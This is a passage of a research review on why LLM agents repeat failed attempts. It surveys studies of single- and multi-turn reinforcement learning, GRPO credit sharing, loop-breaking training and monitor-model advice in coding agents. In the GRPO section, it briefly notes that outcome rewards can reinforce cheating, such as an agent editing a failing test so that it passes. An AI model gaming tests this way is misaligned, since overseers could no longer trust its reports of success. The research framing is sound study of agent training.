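The evidence that agents need to know why an attempt failed is weaker than the evidence that they need some sign that it failed. In Gumaan's tests, a bare note that an attempt had failed lowered the probability of an exact repeat at least as much as a note with a diagnosis. The diagnosis might still help a model choose a better call, which this measure would miss. The warnings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not explain what was wrong with the solutions, so their failure is not evidence against giving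 reasons. In Chen and colleagues' conversations, users stated exactly which number was wrong and the models still often answered incorrectly, which is more of a problem for the idea that agents need reasons.

Summaries also helped less than one would expect from the idea. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, tested agents in eight environments, including mazes and online shopping. With the full history, Qwen3-8B scored 54 on average. When the harness cut the history to the latest exchange every time it reached 12 exchanges, the score rose to 69, and adding a summary of the deleted part did not change it. GPT-4o-mini scored 65 with the full history, 71 with the cuts and 68 with the summaries. The summaries may have left out the reasons for failures, and agents in a maze probably need those reasons less than coding agents do.

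No experiment has compared how often strong coding models return to rejected approaches when the same sessions are run with all the reasoning, with none of it, and with only a line on why each approach failed. The Claude Code bug created something close to the condition without reasoning, but Anthropic has not published a count of how often the model returned to rejected approaches.

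## Reinforcement learning on single answers and the "try again" test

Single-turn training gives a model no practice at responding when its answer is rejected. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu and colleagues argue that this makes models worse at changing their answers. Their July 2025 experiments are the most direct evidence that outcome rewards can cause repetition.

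### The same wrong answer five times

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on single-turn maths problems. They then let it answer each problem up to five times, telling it after every wrong answer that it was incorrect and should try again. On nearly 70% of the problems it never got right, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times.

That share covers only conversations in which the model never found the right answer. A model that changes its answer has more chances to find the right one and be excluded, so the share is lower among all conversations that began with a wrong answer.

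To compare models before and after training, Liu and colleagues used pairs of public models. They counted "effective" answers, meaning answers that the model had not already given in the same conversation, as a share of all its answers. The share fell in every pair, though by very different amounts:

| Training method | Model size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32B | 78.0% | 65.7% |
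| PPO | 7B | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5B | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5B | 34.0% | 24.3% |

The four methods are variants of the same basic procedure, and the model pairs also differ in size and training data, so the table can't show which method does the most harm. A model that gave the same answer five times would score 20%, so the 15.4% must come from longer conversations or a different way of counting. The two smallest models repeated themselves most of the time even before training.

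In one printed example, the letters of the alphabet take their values from a repeating pattern of numbers with one unknown, X, and the letters of "numeric" add up to −1. X is 1, because C has the value X and the other six letters add up to −2. Before single-turn training, the model answered 2, 0, −1, 1 and −1 over five turns. Its fourth answer was correct, but the checker rejected it, perhaps because the model wrote "X = 1" instead of the number alone. After the training, the model answered 2 five times, with nearly the same reasoning each time.

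### Collision probability and entropy

Liu and colleagues explain the repetition by the collision probability, $\sum_y q(y)^2$, which is the chance that two independent attempts agree. They relate it to entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers:

$$H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\ln q(y)$$

Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer. The collision probability can never be lower than $e^{-H}$:

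$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \ge e^{-H(q)}$$

The left side is the average of $q(y)$ over the answers the model gives. The inequality follows because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and the average of $\ln q(y)$ is $-H$.

| Answer probabilities | Two attempts agree | Lower bound | Five attempts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

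If training lowers a model's entropy, it raises the minimum rate at which independent attempts give the same answer. A model making independent attempts would need to put about 93% of its probability on one answer to give that answer five times in 70% of conversations.

But this argument applies only to a model that ignores feedback. A model that uses feedback could be completely certain of one answer and then, once told it was wrong, completely certain of another. Its entropy would be zero on both turns, yet it would never repeat itself. A model can also repeat itself more often than the formula predicts, because models tend to copy failed attempts in their context, as Gumaan found with tool calls. Comparing the five-turn conversations with five independent attempts at the same problems would show whether "try again" made the model more or less likely to repeat itself, but the 70% figure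 comes without that comparison.

A model can gain a lot from "try again", even though the feedback doesn't explain what went wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. Three independent attempts would find the right answer 49% of the time, but a model that rules out each rejected answer is certain to find it by the third attempt.

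### Training with "try again"

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to include the retries in training. The model gets up to five turns per problem, and after each wrong answer it sees its earlier answers and a request to try again. The reward is

$$R = \gamma^{t} - \lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right)$$

The first term is smaller the later the right answer comes, and zero if it never comes. Here $t$ is the number of turns and $\gamma$ is set to 0.5. In the second term, $E$ is the number of different answers, $T$ is the total number of answers, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for repeats. The penalty is $0.8\lambda$ for five identical answers and zero for five different ones.

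These are the success rates within five turns on the type of maths problem used in training:

| Model | Before training | Single-turn training | "Try again" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.9% | 74.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4% | 85.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3% | 53.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.8% | 86.7% | 92.2% |

Training with retries added 5 to 11 points, far less than single-turn training had already added. After single-turn training, a model can therefore solve more problems even if it repeats itself more, because it needs fewer retries. Part of the gain from single-turn training may only be better formatting.

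With the penalty for repeated answers, the share of new answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training. This partly reflects the penalty's direct incentive to give new answers, which need not come from new strategies. If a model repeated its faulty method but made a different arithmetic error, its answer would still count as new.

The gains mostly carried over to other subjects, but the scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, suggest that a lot of repetition remained. GPQA normally offers four options. If the researchers kept them, a model that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right by its fourth answer, and five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. The 3B model succeeded on only 52% of the questions after "try again" training, about the same as before any training.

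Chung, Du and Fu had tested a similar idea in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (March 2025). They trained a 1.5B maths model on about 8,000 questions and randomly allowed it between one and five attempts at each. The model knew how many attempts it had left. A right answer earned the full reward on any attempt, and repeated answers were not penalised.

On five maths benchmarks, the model trained on retries raised its average accuracy from 45.6% with one attempt to 52.5% with two. A model with single-turn training went from 42.3% to 43.2%. The second attempt therefore corrected about 13% of the retry-trained model's failures and less than 2% of the single-turn model's. A third and fourth attempt added only 1.3 points for the retry-trained model.

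Chung and colleagues did not count repeated answers, so the single-turn model may have given new wrong answers instead of repeating old ones. In their sample conversation, the model first finds two candidates, 140/3 and 14, and picks the larger. After that answer is rejected, it picks 14. It only had to eliminate one candidate, which is easier than finding a new method.

### A study that found little benefit

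In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from training with retries. They object that the "try again" experiment compared retries by one model with independent attempts by the other. They trained the same 3B model on grade-school maths with and without retries, then tested both versions with eight turns and with eight independent attempts. The two did about equally well with eight turns, but the version trained with retries did worse on independent attempts.

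In these tests, the model always chose its most probable next token, so its eight independent attempts would be practically identical and their score is effectively the score for one answer. The single-turn model did about as well on this measure as it did with eight turns, so seven chances to retry barely helped it. The model trained on retries started lower and caught up, so it made some use of them. This fits the claim that single-turn training produces models that are poor at revising their answers, although a user who wants the right answer the first time would still prefer the single-turn model.

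The objection also doesn't apply to all the evidence for "try again" training. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues gave every model the same number of turns. The models trained over five or ten turns did better, and their lead grew with the number of turns.

### Solutions that the model stops starting

Low entropy matters for repetition only if training narrows what a model produces. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A program can list every solution, so they could calculate what share the model found. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward and sampled 320 attempts at each of 150 puzzles.

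| Training step | Right on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The variety of solutions grew at first, because the untrained model seldom wrote a valid one, but fell by two thirds after step 50. The model also stopped solving some puzzles it had solved earlier. This does not explain the narrowing, because on the 58 puzzles it solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share of solutions it found still fell from 56% to 29%.

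Zhou and Li then tested whether the model could no longer carry out the missing solutions or had only stopped starting them. For example, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 both make 24 from the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9, and both begin with "4 ×". When the researchers supplied an opening like this, the fully trained model reached a solution that began that way 21% of the time, compared with 2% when it chose its own opening. The model had used 28 openings at step 50 that it never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given one of these at step 275, it succeeded 53% of the time, slightly more often than at step 50.

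Asking the model for a different method raised the share of solutions found only from 11.1% to 12.5%. The context contained no failed attempt, so this was not a "try again" test. Still, if coding agents behave similarly, telling the agent in the install run to "try something else" would help much less than telling it to "use a version that is already compiled".

The same narrowing occurs in ordinary maths problems. On one question about a batch of cookies, a 7B model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After reinforcement learning, the model never worked backwards in 64 attempts. Narrowing leads to further narrowing because training can reinforce only the solutions the model samples. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that correct approaches rarely come back once their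 sampling rate falls too low.

This doesn't happen to every model. OLMo-3, another 7B model, had already learned from worked examples and from comparisons between better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from 51% to 61%, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.27 to 1.14, compared with a fall from 1.06 to 0.74 in the Qwen model of the same size. The two models differ in many ways besides the order of their training, so the earlier stages may not explain OLMo-3's smaller drop.

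Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, sampled 640 attempts at each of 60 competition problems and found that learning from examples reduced the variety of a 7B model's answers, and that reinforcement learning reduced it much more. But a count of different answers falls whenever a model gets better, since most maths problems have one right answer. For perseveration, the variety among wrong answers matters more. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tracked this variety on maze problems, where it stayed level during ordinary training although the model's entropy fell. Rewarding the model for getting at least one of several attempts right kept entropy high.

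### Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones

Whether training narrows a model also depends on which answers it learns from. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two halves of ordinary training. They trained one version of a 7B maths model only to make its right answers more probable, and another only to make its wrong answers less probable.

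| Training | Right on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right and wrong answers (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training that only penalized wrong answers improved the model's first attempt nearly as much as ordinary training did, and the model could still solve as many problems with 256 attempts as before. Most of the narrowing came from rewarding right answers, though ordinary training, which does both, lost only 1.4 points.

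A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It computes these from an internal score for each answer, and a training step changes the scores:

| Training step | Change for A | Change for B | Change for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward B | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| Penalize A | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Penalize C | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |

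Rewarding one correct answer makes all the others less probable, even if some of them are also correct. If training penalizes a wrong answer instead, the alternatives become more probable, and the likeliest of them gains most. Zhu and colleagues argue that penalties therefore let a model explore other answers to which it already assigns a reasonable probability. Training on wrong answers also stops changing the model once it no longer makes the mistake, so this training doesn't keep strengthening a single favourite answer.

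The last row shows a complication that Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond the Sampled Token*. When training penalizes an unlikely answer, the model's most likely answer gains the most probability, and it may also be wrong. They tracked the probabilities of individual tokens and found that learning only from wrong answers slowed the narrowing but didn't stop it. Their method penalizes a wrong choice more heavily when it was the model's most likely one, and shares the reward for a right choice among several likely candidates.

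Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the split with three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and got less encouraging results. Wrong answers again kept entropy high, but training on either half alone harmed a model that had already learned to reason from examples. Another model eventually produced garbled text when it learned only from wrong answers, because training kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. When it learned only from right answers, it began to guess without reasoning. Using both and giving wrong answers twice the weight worked best.

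None of this trains a model to respond to a rejection. Penalizing a wrong answer during training changes how the model later answers the same kind of question, but an agent in the middle of a task has to respond to a failure without further training. Greater variety in its answers makes an accidental repeat less likely, but the model still has to learn to try something else when told that an answer is incorrect.

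### Code and larger models

The closest thing to a replication in programming is *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which predates the "try again" experiment. It trained two Llama 3.1 models on competition problems, with up to three attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the model saw the results of a few public tests, including any error messages. The reward depended on whether the final program passed all the tests, including hidden ones, with a small penalty for invalid code.

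| Model | Three independent attempts | Three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before this training, feedback barely helped the models, and they would "frequently repeat previous solutions". Afterwards they made larger changes between attempts and repaired more errors. When the researchers substituted test results from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired far fewer programs, so they were using the content of the feedback and not merely varying their code. The size of a text change is still a poor guide to whether the strategy changed, as in the install run.

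This result supports the remedy for code at 70B, with informative feedback. It doesn't confirm that single-turn training causes the problem, because the Llama models already repeated themselves before Gehring and colleagues trained them. It shows that a reward based almost entirely on the final result can reduce repetition if the training includes failed attempts. *MURPHY* (2025) also improved on earlier methods by up to 6 points when training code models of 1.7B to 7B on their own errors, but it measured success, not repetition.

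Without such training, small code models may do better if they start over without seeing the failed attempt. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), 1.5B and 3B models solved more problems with fresh attempts than with repairs, and a 7B model solved about as many either way. Replacing the real test feedback with uninformative text made no detectable difference at any size.

There is less evidence that single-turn training causes repetition in large models than in small ones. Zhou and Li also found narrowing at 14B, and the public 32B model gave fewer new answers after training, but the 32B result comes from a single pair of models on maths problems. GPT-5 and o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason with reinforcement learning, made no perseverative responses on the hard text version of the card test. OpenAI does not publish how much of that training included feedback on failed attempts, so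 these results could mean either that the harm disappears with scale or that OpenAI already prevents it by training with such feedback.

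## Reinforcement learning over many turns and recovery from errors

Multi-turn training lets a model practise on its own failed attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, released by Zhu and colleagues in November 2026, provides the strongest evidence that this helps. It compares small models before and after such training. The trained models recovered from errors more often, but in ordinary situations their individual steps were no better than before. Liu and colleagues found that single-turn training, by contrast, made models repeat wrong answers more.

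### Steps after an injected error

The main comparison uses Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained with an outcome reward. In the coding test, the model has up to ten turns to submit a complete program, see the results of automatic tests, and revise the program. The other test with step-by-step scores is FrozenLake, a maze game on a grid.

Zhu and colleagues collected situations from the middle of runs, half from the original model and half from the trained one. Both models read the same history in each situation and proposed 16 next steps, and the researchers compared their average scores. A program's score is the share of tests it passes. In the maze, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards and multiplying by 0.95 for every further move. If reaching the goal is worth 1, being four moves away is worth 0.81 and being six moves away is worth 0.74.

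They then repeated the comparison just after an error. In the maze, the error was a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In the coding test, a smaller model altered the program, and the researchers kept the altered versions that passed fewer tests. They also let both models continue from the same errors to the end of the task.

| Measure | Coding | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's step is better, ordinary situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
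| Trained model's step is better, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Original model succeeds after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model succeeds after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Some of the cases outside the 46.8% may have been ties, so the original model wasn't necessarily better in all of them. On average, the trained model's ordinary steps were about as good as the original's or slightly worse.

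The contrast between ordinary situations and errors is less clear in coding than in the maze. An agent has no reason to continue once its program passes the tests, so most of the "ordinary" coding situations presumably also follow a failed program. The difference may then be between the models' own failures and damage that another model did to their code. The agent can repair such damage by restoring an earlier, better version if one is still in the context, which requires using the feedback but not giving up a strategy. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their injected errors are only "proxies".

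The scoring may also undervalue a change of strategy, because a programmer who abandons a hopeless approach often starts with a version that passes fewer tests than the old program would with one more patch.

Two further results suggest that the trained model also recovers better from natural errors. In a test of tool use, the researchers took 191 histories that contained a failed call, roughly half from each model's runs. The trained model corrected the call on its next step in 41.4% of cases and the original in 27.2%. In one case, the trained model removed an argument that the tool did not support instead of repeating the mistake. The trained model's steps also tended to be worse than the original's early in a run and better later, and in the coding test only runs with several failures reach those later steps.

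Zhu and colleagues do not count repeated strategies, so an uncorrected call could be an exact repeat or a new mistake. Their results are good evidence of better recovery but only indirect evidence of less perseveration.

The trained models also showed little sign of the narrowing that can follow single-turn training. They still solved more tasks than the original models when both had up to 128 independent attempts.

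### Why the advantage needs many turns

An agent that is better at recovering from errors needs enough turns for that advantage to show. Suppose agent A solves 30% of problems on its first turn and 10% of the remaining ones on each later turn, while agent B solves 20% of the remaining problems on every turn. After one turn, A leads by 30% to 20%. After two turns they are almost level, at 37% and 36%, and after ten turns B leads by 89% to 73%.

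The trained models behaved like agent B. The table gives the share of coding problems each version solved in at least one of eight attempts. "Standard" training always allowed ten turns, and BudgetMix is the remedy Zhu and colleagues propose.

| Share of the ten turns allowed | 4B, original | 4B, standard | 4B, BudgetMix | 8B, original | 8B, standard | 8B, BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
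| 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% | 42.8% | 31.5% | 45.5% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 54.3% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 59.8% |
| 75% | 47.3% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

With a quarter of the turns, standard training made both models worse than they were before training. The tasks were still solvable, since a perfect programmer could solve each one in a single turn.

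During standard training on the coding tasks, the average reward for a whole run rose by 0.33, while the average score of single steps fell by about 0.10. This is probably because the outcome reward is the same whether the agent succeeds on the first turn or the tenth, so a careless early program doesn't lower the reward if the agent fixes it later.

During training, BudgetMix sets a random turn limit for each task, between 10% and 100% of the usual maximum, so a coding task may allow one to ten turns. The prompt includes the total number of turns and the number remaining. The model gets no reward if it runs out of turns before succeeding.

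Across four types of task, two model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat standard training by an average of 7.5 percentage points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half, 4.0 with three quarters and about one with all of them. The quality of single steps stayed level or rose slightly during this training, so the models learned to recover better without getting worse at first attempts.

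BudgetMix should also discourage useless repetition. A pointless retry does little harm when nine turns remain, but if it uses up the last turn, the agent loses the whole reward. Zhu and colleagues did not directly test whether BudgetMix reduces repetition. A tight turn limit could also discourage useful steps, such as running a check before editing or rerunning a flaky test.

A more direct approach is to reward good steps as well as good outcomes, which requires a way to identify good steps. In the maze, where the exact value of every move is known, these rewards helped even when turns were scarce. In the tool-use test, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, rate each action from 0 to 10, but even its ratings were not a reliable training signal.

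### How GRPO shares out credit

Giving every step in a run the same credit may also reward repetition. GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these results, works this way. It samples a group of runs at the same task and compares each run's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of run $i$, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. $A_i$ is called the advantage. Training makes every step of a run more probable if the run's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two successful runs get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1.

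In the install task, an invented group of four runs might look like this:

| Run | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage of every command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three failed source builds, then `psycopg2-binary` | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Ten failed source builds | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | One failed source build, then a damaging edit | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | One failed source build, then `psycopg2-binary` | 1 | +1 |

The second and third builds in run 1 were useless, but training reinforces them as much as the command that solved the problem. *T2SPO* (2026) gives a similar example from online shopping, in which a redundant search gets the same credit as the successful purchase that follows it. An outcome reward can also reinforce a switch to cheating, such as editing a failing test to make it pass.

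Conversely, GRPO can penalize good steps in a failed run. In an example from *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026), an agent finds the right product and colour but never clicks "buy", so the run gets no reward. If other runs in the group succeed, GRPO makes all the steps in the failed run less probable, including the good ones.

If every run in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This is a serious problem for training recovery, since the hardest errors are the ones no run overcomes. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) addresses it by adding a simulated diagnosis of the error to each failed tool call and sampling several new attempts from that point. The training then includes many more examples of recovery.

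Useless steps are common in successful runs. In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B model on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They compared each action with a map of valid steps built from known solutions. About 40% of the actions in successful GRPO runs were "unreasonable" by this standard. This figure includes actions that caused errors, but it does not show how many actions were repeats.

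When Ding and colleagues stopped giving these actions credit in successful runs, the success rate rose from 70% to 83% in ALFWorld and from 57% to 65% in WebShop. The useless steps had evidently been hindering learning. But part of the gain may come from the map, which adds information about correct solutions that an outcome reward lacks.

### Whether shared credit teaches repetition

Failed runs also contain useless repeats, and GRPO penalizes those. In the group of four, run 1 has two repeated builds with an advantage of +1, while run 2 has nine with an advantage of −1, so training on the group discourages repetition overall. If run 2 had failed for a different reason, without any repeats, training on the group would have encouraged repetition.

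The version of GRPO that Ding and colleagues describe divides each run's contribution by its length, so the penalty for a long loop may be smaller than it looks. If all commands are equally long, the repeats in run 1 count for +2/4 and those in run 2 for −9/10. A run with a hundred failed builds would add −99/100, a penalty only slightly larger than that for the run with ten.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, argue that GRPO should discourage harmful steps on average. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake with probability $q$, and the mistake raises the risk of failure by $r$. The group's average already includes the runs with the mistake, so these runs fall short of it by $(1-q)r$ on average. Since they make up a share $q$ of the group, the mistake's expected advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, is

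$$-q(1-q)r$$

This is negative whenever the mistake does harm and the agent sometimes avoids it. If $r$ is 0.2, the result is −0.05 for a mistake the agent makes half the time, but only about −0.01 for one it makes 95% of the time. An established habit therefore gets very little correction. The correction also nearly disappears if $r$ is close to zero, as it may be for a useless retry when many turns remain. Shorter limits, as in BudgetMix, would raise $r$.

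Useless steps waste turns and can also make an agent less likely to succeed afterward. In one ALFWorld run, Ding and colleagues inserted four useless actions into the agent's history without changing the state of the game, and the share of successful continuations fell from 82% to 58%. They tested only one situation, with 50 continuations per version, but the result fits the earlier evidence that models do worse with errors in their context.

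Repetition persisted in the text game that Liu and colleagues studied. They took repeated actions from runs at different stages of training and sampled the model's next action ten times in each situation. The model did not become less likely to choose the repeated action during training, and the share of situations in which it chose that action in at least five of the ten samples rose. They also cite an earlier study, *RLVMR*, in which agents took more repeated actions after GRPO training.

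The rising share is weaker evidence than it seems, because the situations came from each training stage's own runs. If training removed the occasional repeats first, persistent ones would make up a growing share of the remaining repeats, even if the total number of repeats fell.

Liu and colleagues blame the similarity of the training examples. Successive situations in a run differ by only one new observation, and the same few actions are repeatedly available. Training that makes an action more probable in one situation also makes it more probable in similar ones. In the install task, for example, rewarding `pip install psycopg2` after the agent has installed the missing program might also make the command more probable when the program is still missing.

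They tested this by training the model on a single example and found that action probabilities also shifted in other examples, most strongly for the same action. They then added training in judging whether actions were good or bad, which should help the model tell such situations apart. The 1.5B model's average success rate in ALFWorld rose from 81% to 87%. This supports their explanation, but the success rate doesn't measure repetition.

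A study on tasks closer to programming found less repetition after training on outcomes. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, used CodeGym, where agents solve problems through long series of tool calls. They counted a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. The harness summarized the history whenever it grew beyond 4,096 tokens, which made loops more common. These are their results for Qwen3-8B:

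| Training | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Pairs ranked by task success | 34.7% | 25.7% | 11.0 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

Both trained versions learned from pairs of responses. Training made the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. DeLoop treats a repeated call as the worse response and the agent's next non-repeated action as the better one, so it does not need to know whether the agent succeeded. In one run, an agent kept searching for an unvisited server and finding the same one, because it never marked the server as visited. Training on the pair from this run teaches the agent to mark the server instead of searching again.

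GRPO with a penalty for each repeated call reduced the share of looping runs to 15.0%. But Chen and colleagues did not run the comparison needed here, GRPO with task success as the reward, because they expected too few groups to have any difference in reward to learn from.

Breaking the loops hardly changed how many tasks the 8B model solved, so many of its loops probably occurred because it couldn't solve the task anyway. The drop from 15 steps to fewer than 5 may also mean that the model learned to give up sooner, which would leave fewer steps in which to loop. DeLoop raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 38% to 45%, so at least some of that model's loops had been keeping it from solving tasks.

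Nobody has shown that GRPO's shared credit teaches coding agents to repeat themselves. A direct test would train the same agent with and without credit for useless repeats, then count the repeats in new runs. Ding and colleagues ran a similar training comparison but measured success and training speed instead of repetition.

### Failed runs by GPT-4 and o1

An older comparison is often relevant to claims that newer models perseverate less. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. They assigned one cause to each:

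| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repetition caused 39% of GPT-4's failures and 6% of o1's. The study's definition of repetition covers agents that keep doing something that makes no progress "without trying other approaches", which is close to this report's working definition of perseveration.

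Premature abandonment accounted for half of o1's failures and a quarter of GPT-4's, but this is weak evidence that o1 replaced perseveration with giving up. Each failure has only one label, so when repetition becomes rarer, the combined share of the other labels has to rise. Among the failures not caused by repetition, abandonment accounts for 16 of 30 for o1 (53%) and 8 of 19 for GPT-4 (42%), a small difference for samples of this size.

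The comparison also can't isolate the effect of training. GPT-4 and o1 differ in much more than reinforcement learning, and o1 solved more tasks, so its remaining failures came from harder ones. The harnesses also differed. GPT-4's harness prompted it for one command at a time and ran it. o1's harness prompted it to propose six commands, including three that deliberately departed from its current plan, and to score each one twice, then ran the best. Always prompting for alternatives could reduce repetition without any change in the model.

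Kwa and colleagues also noticed better recovery in GPT-4o, which came out before o1, so the improvement did not begin with o1's training. In a debugging task, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried several times to insert code into a file with a text-editing command and kept getting indentation errors and duplicated functions. It then rewrote the whole file, which worked. In the same task, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and never fixed it.

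### Greedy choices and the gap between knowing and doing

Comparing the same model before and after training avoids most of these problems. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using three sizes of Gemma 2 and a simple game. The model sees a set of coloured buttons with different average payouts and has 50 turns to earn as much as possible. It gets a reward after every press, so it is easy to tell which action earned it.

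To test whether models copy repeated actions, the researchers wrote histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times. The 2B model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, while the 27B model did so only 14% of the time. In histories with up to ten repetitions, reinforcement learning reduced the share of choices that went to the most frequent button from 70% to 35%. The share stayed high when the history contained many more repetitions, so a long loop would still have been hard to leave.

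The larger models, 9B and 27B, had a different weakness. With ten buttons, they tried only 65% of them on average, then kept pressing the best one they had found, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness. This isn't perseveration, because the chosen button gives rewards, but an agent that stops exploring early has fewer alternatives when that button stops working. Training increased the share of buttons that the 2B model tried by about 12 percentage points, after an initial decrease.

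The 27B model also often failed to act on its own reasoning, a difficulty similar to that of Luria's patient in Moscow. Schmied and colleagues asked it to use a standard method that adds a bonus to the average payout of seldom-tried buttons, then press the button with the highest total. The model identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried in 58%.

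Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows this gap between knowing and doing. But they measured the gap in the 27B model, and their main training results are for the 2B and 9B models. Training could also have improved the models' choices by improving their reasoning, without making them follow it more closely.

The trained models still explored too little. An extra reward for each new button they tried raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%, and the models also earned more. Such a bonus would be harder to design for programming, because a bonus for every new command would have rewarded the agent in the install run for three more ways of starting the same failed build.

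## Reminders and richer error messages during a run

A harness can also try to stop repetition during a run, without retraining the model, by reminding the agent that it is repeating itself or by making error messages more informative. The results can also help explain the repetition. If a bare reminder is enough for the agent to solve the task, the agent already had the information it needed, but if only a richer message works, some of that information was missing.

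### Advice from a second model

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta added to its in-house coding agent, which thousands of developers use. Every few steps, a second model reads the run so far and looks for faults such as loops, failing tool calls and departures from the user's instructions. If it finds one, the harness inserts advice into the agent's context, where the user doesn't see it. The agent keeps working during the check, so the advice sometimes arrives after the agent has recovered.

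A loop here means repetitive actions or reasoning with little or no progress. Typical signs are three or more similar tool calls in a row or repeated edits to the same file. Before testing the advice, Nanda and colleagues used a model to classify about 42,800 runs from five weeks of ordinary use, and found loops in 5.21% of them. They also found tool-call failures in 14%. That category includes agents that ignore an error and continue as before, so the loop rate leaves out some perseveration. The researchers required at least 80% of the classifier's positive labels to be correct, but they do not report how many loops it missed.

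Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 3.59% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.18%, although Opus was better at following instructions. Developers may have chosen Opus for harder tasks, where it would have more chances to get stuck. Even so, these figures are not evidence that loops disappear as models improve.

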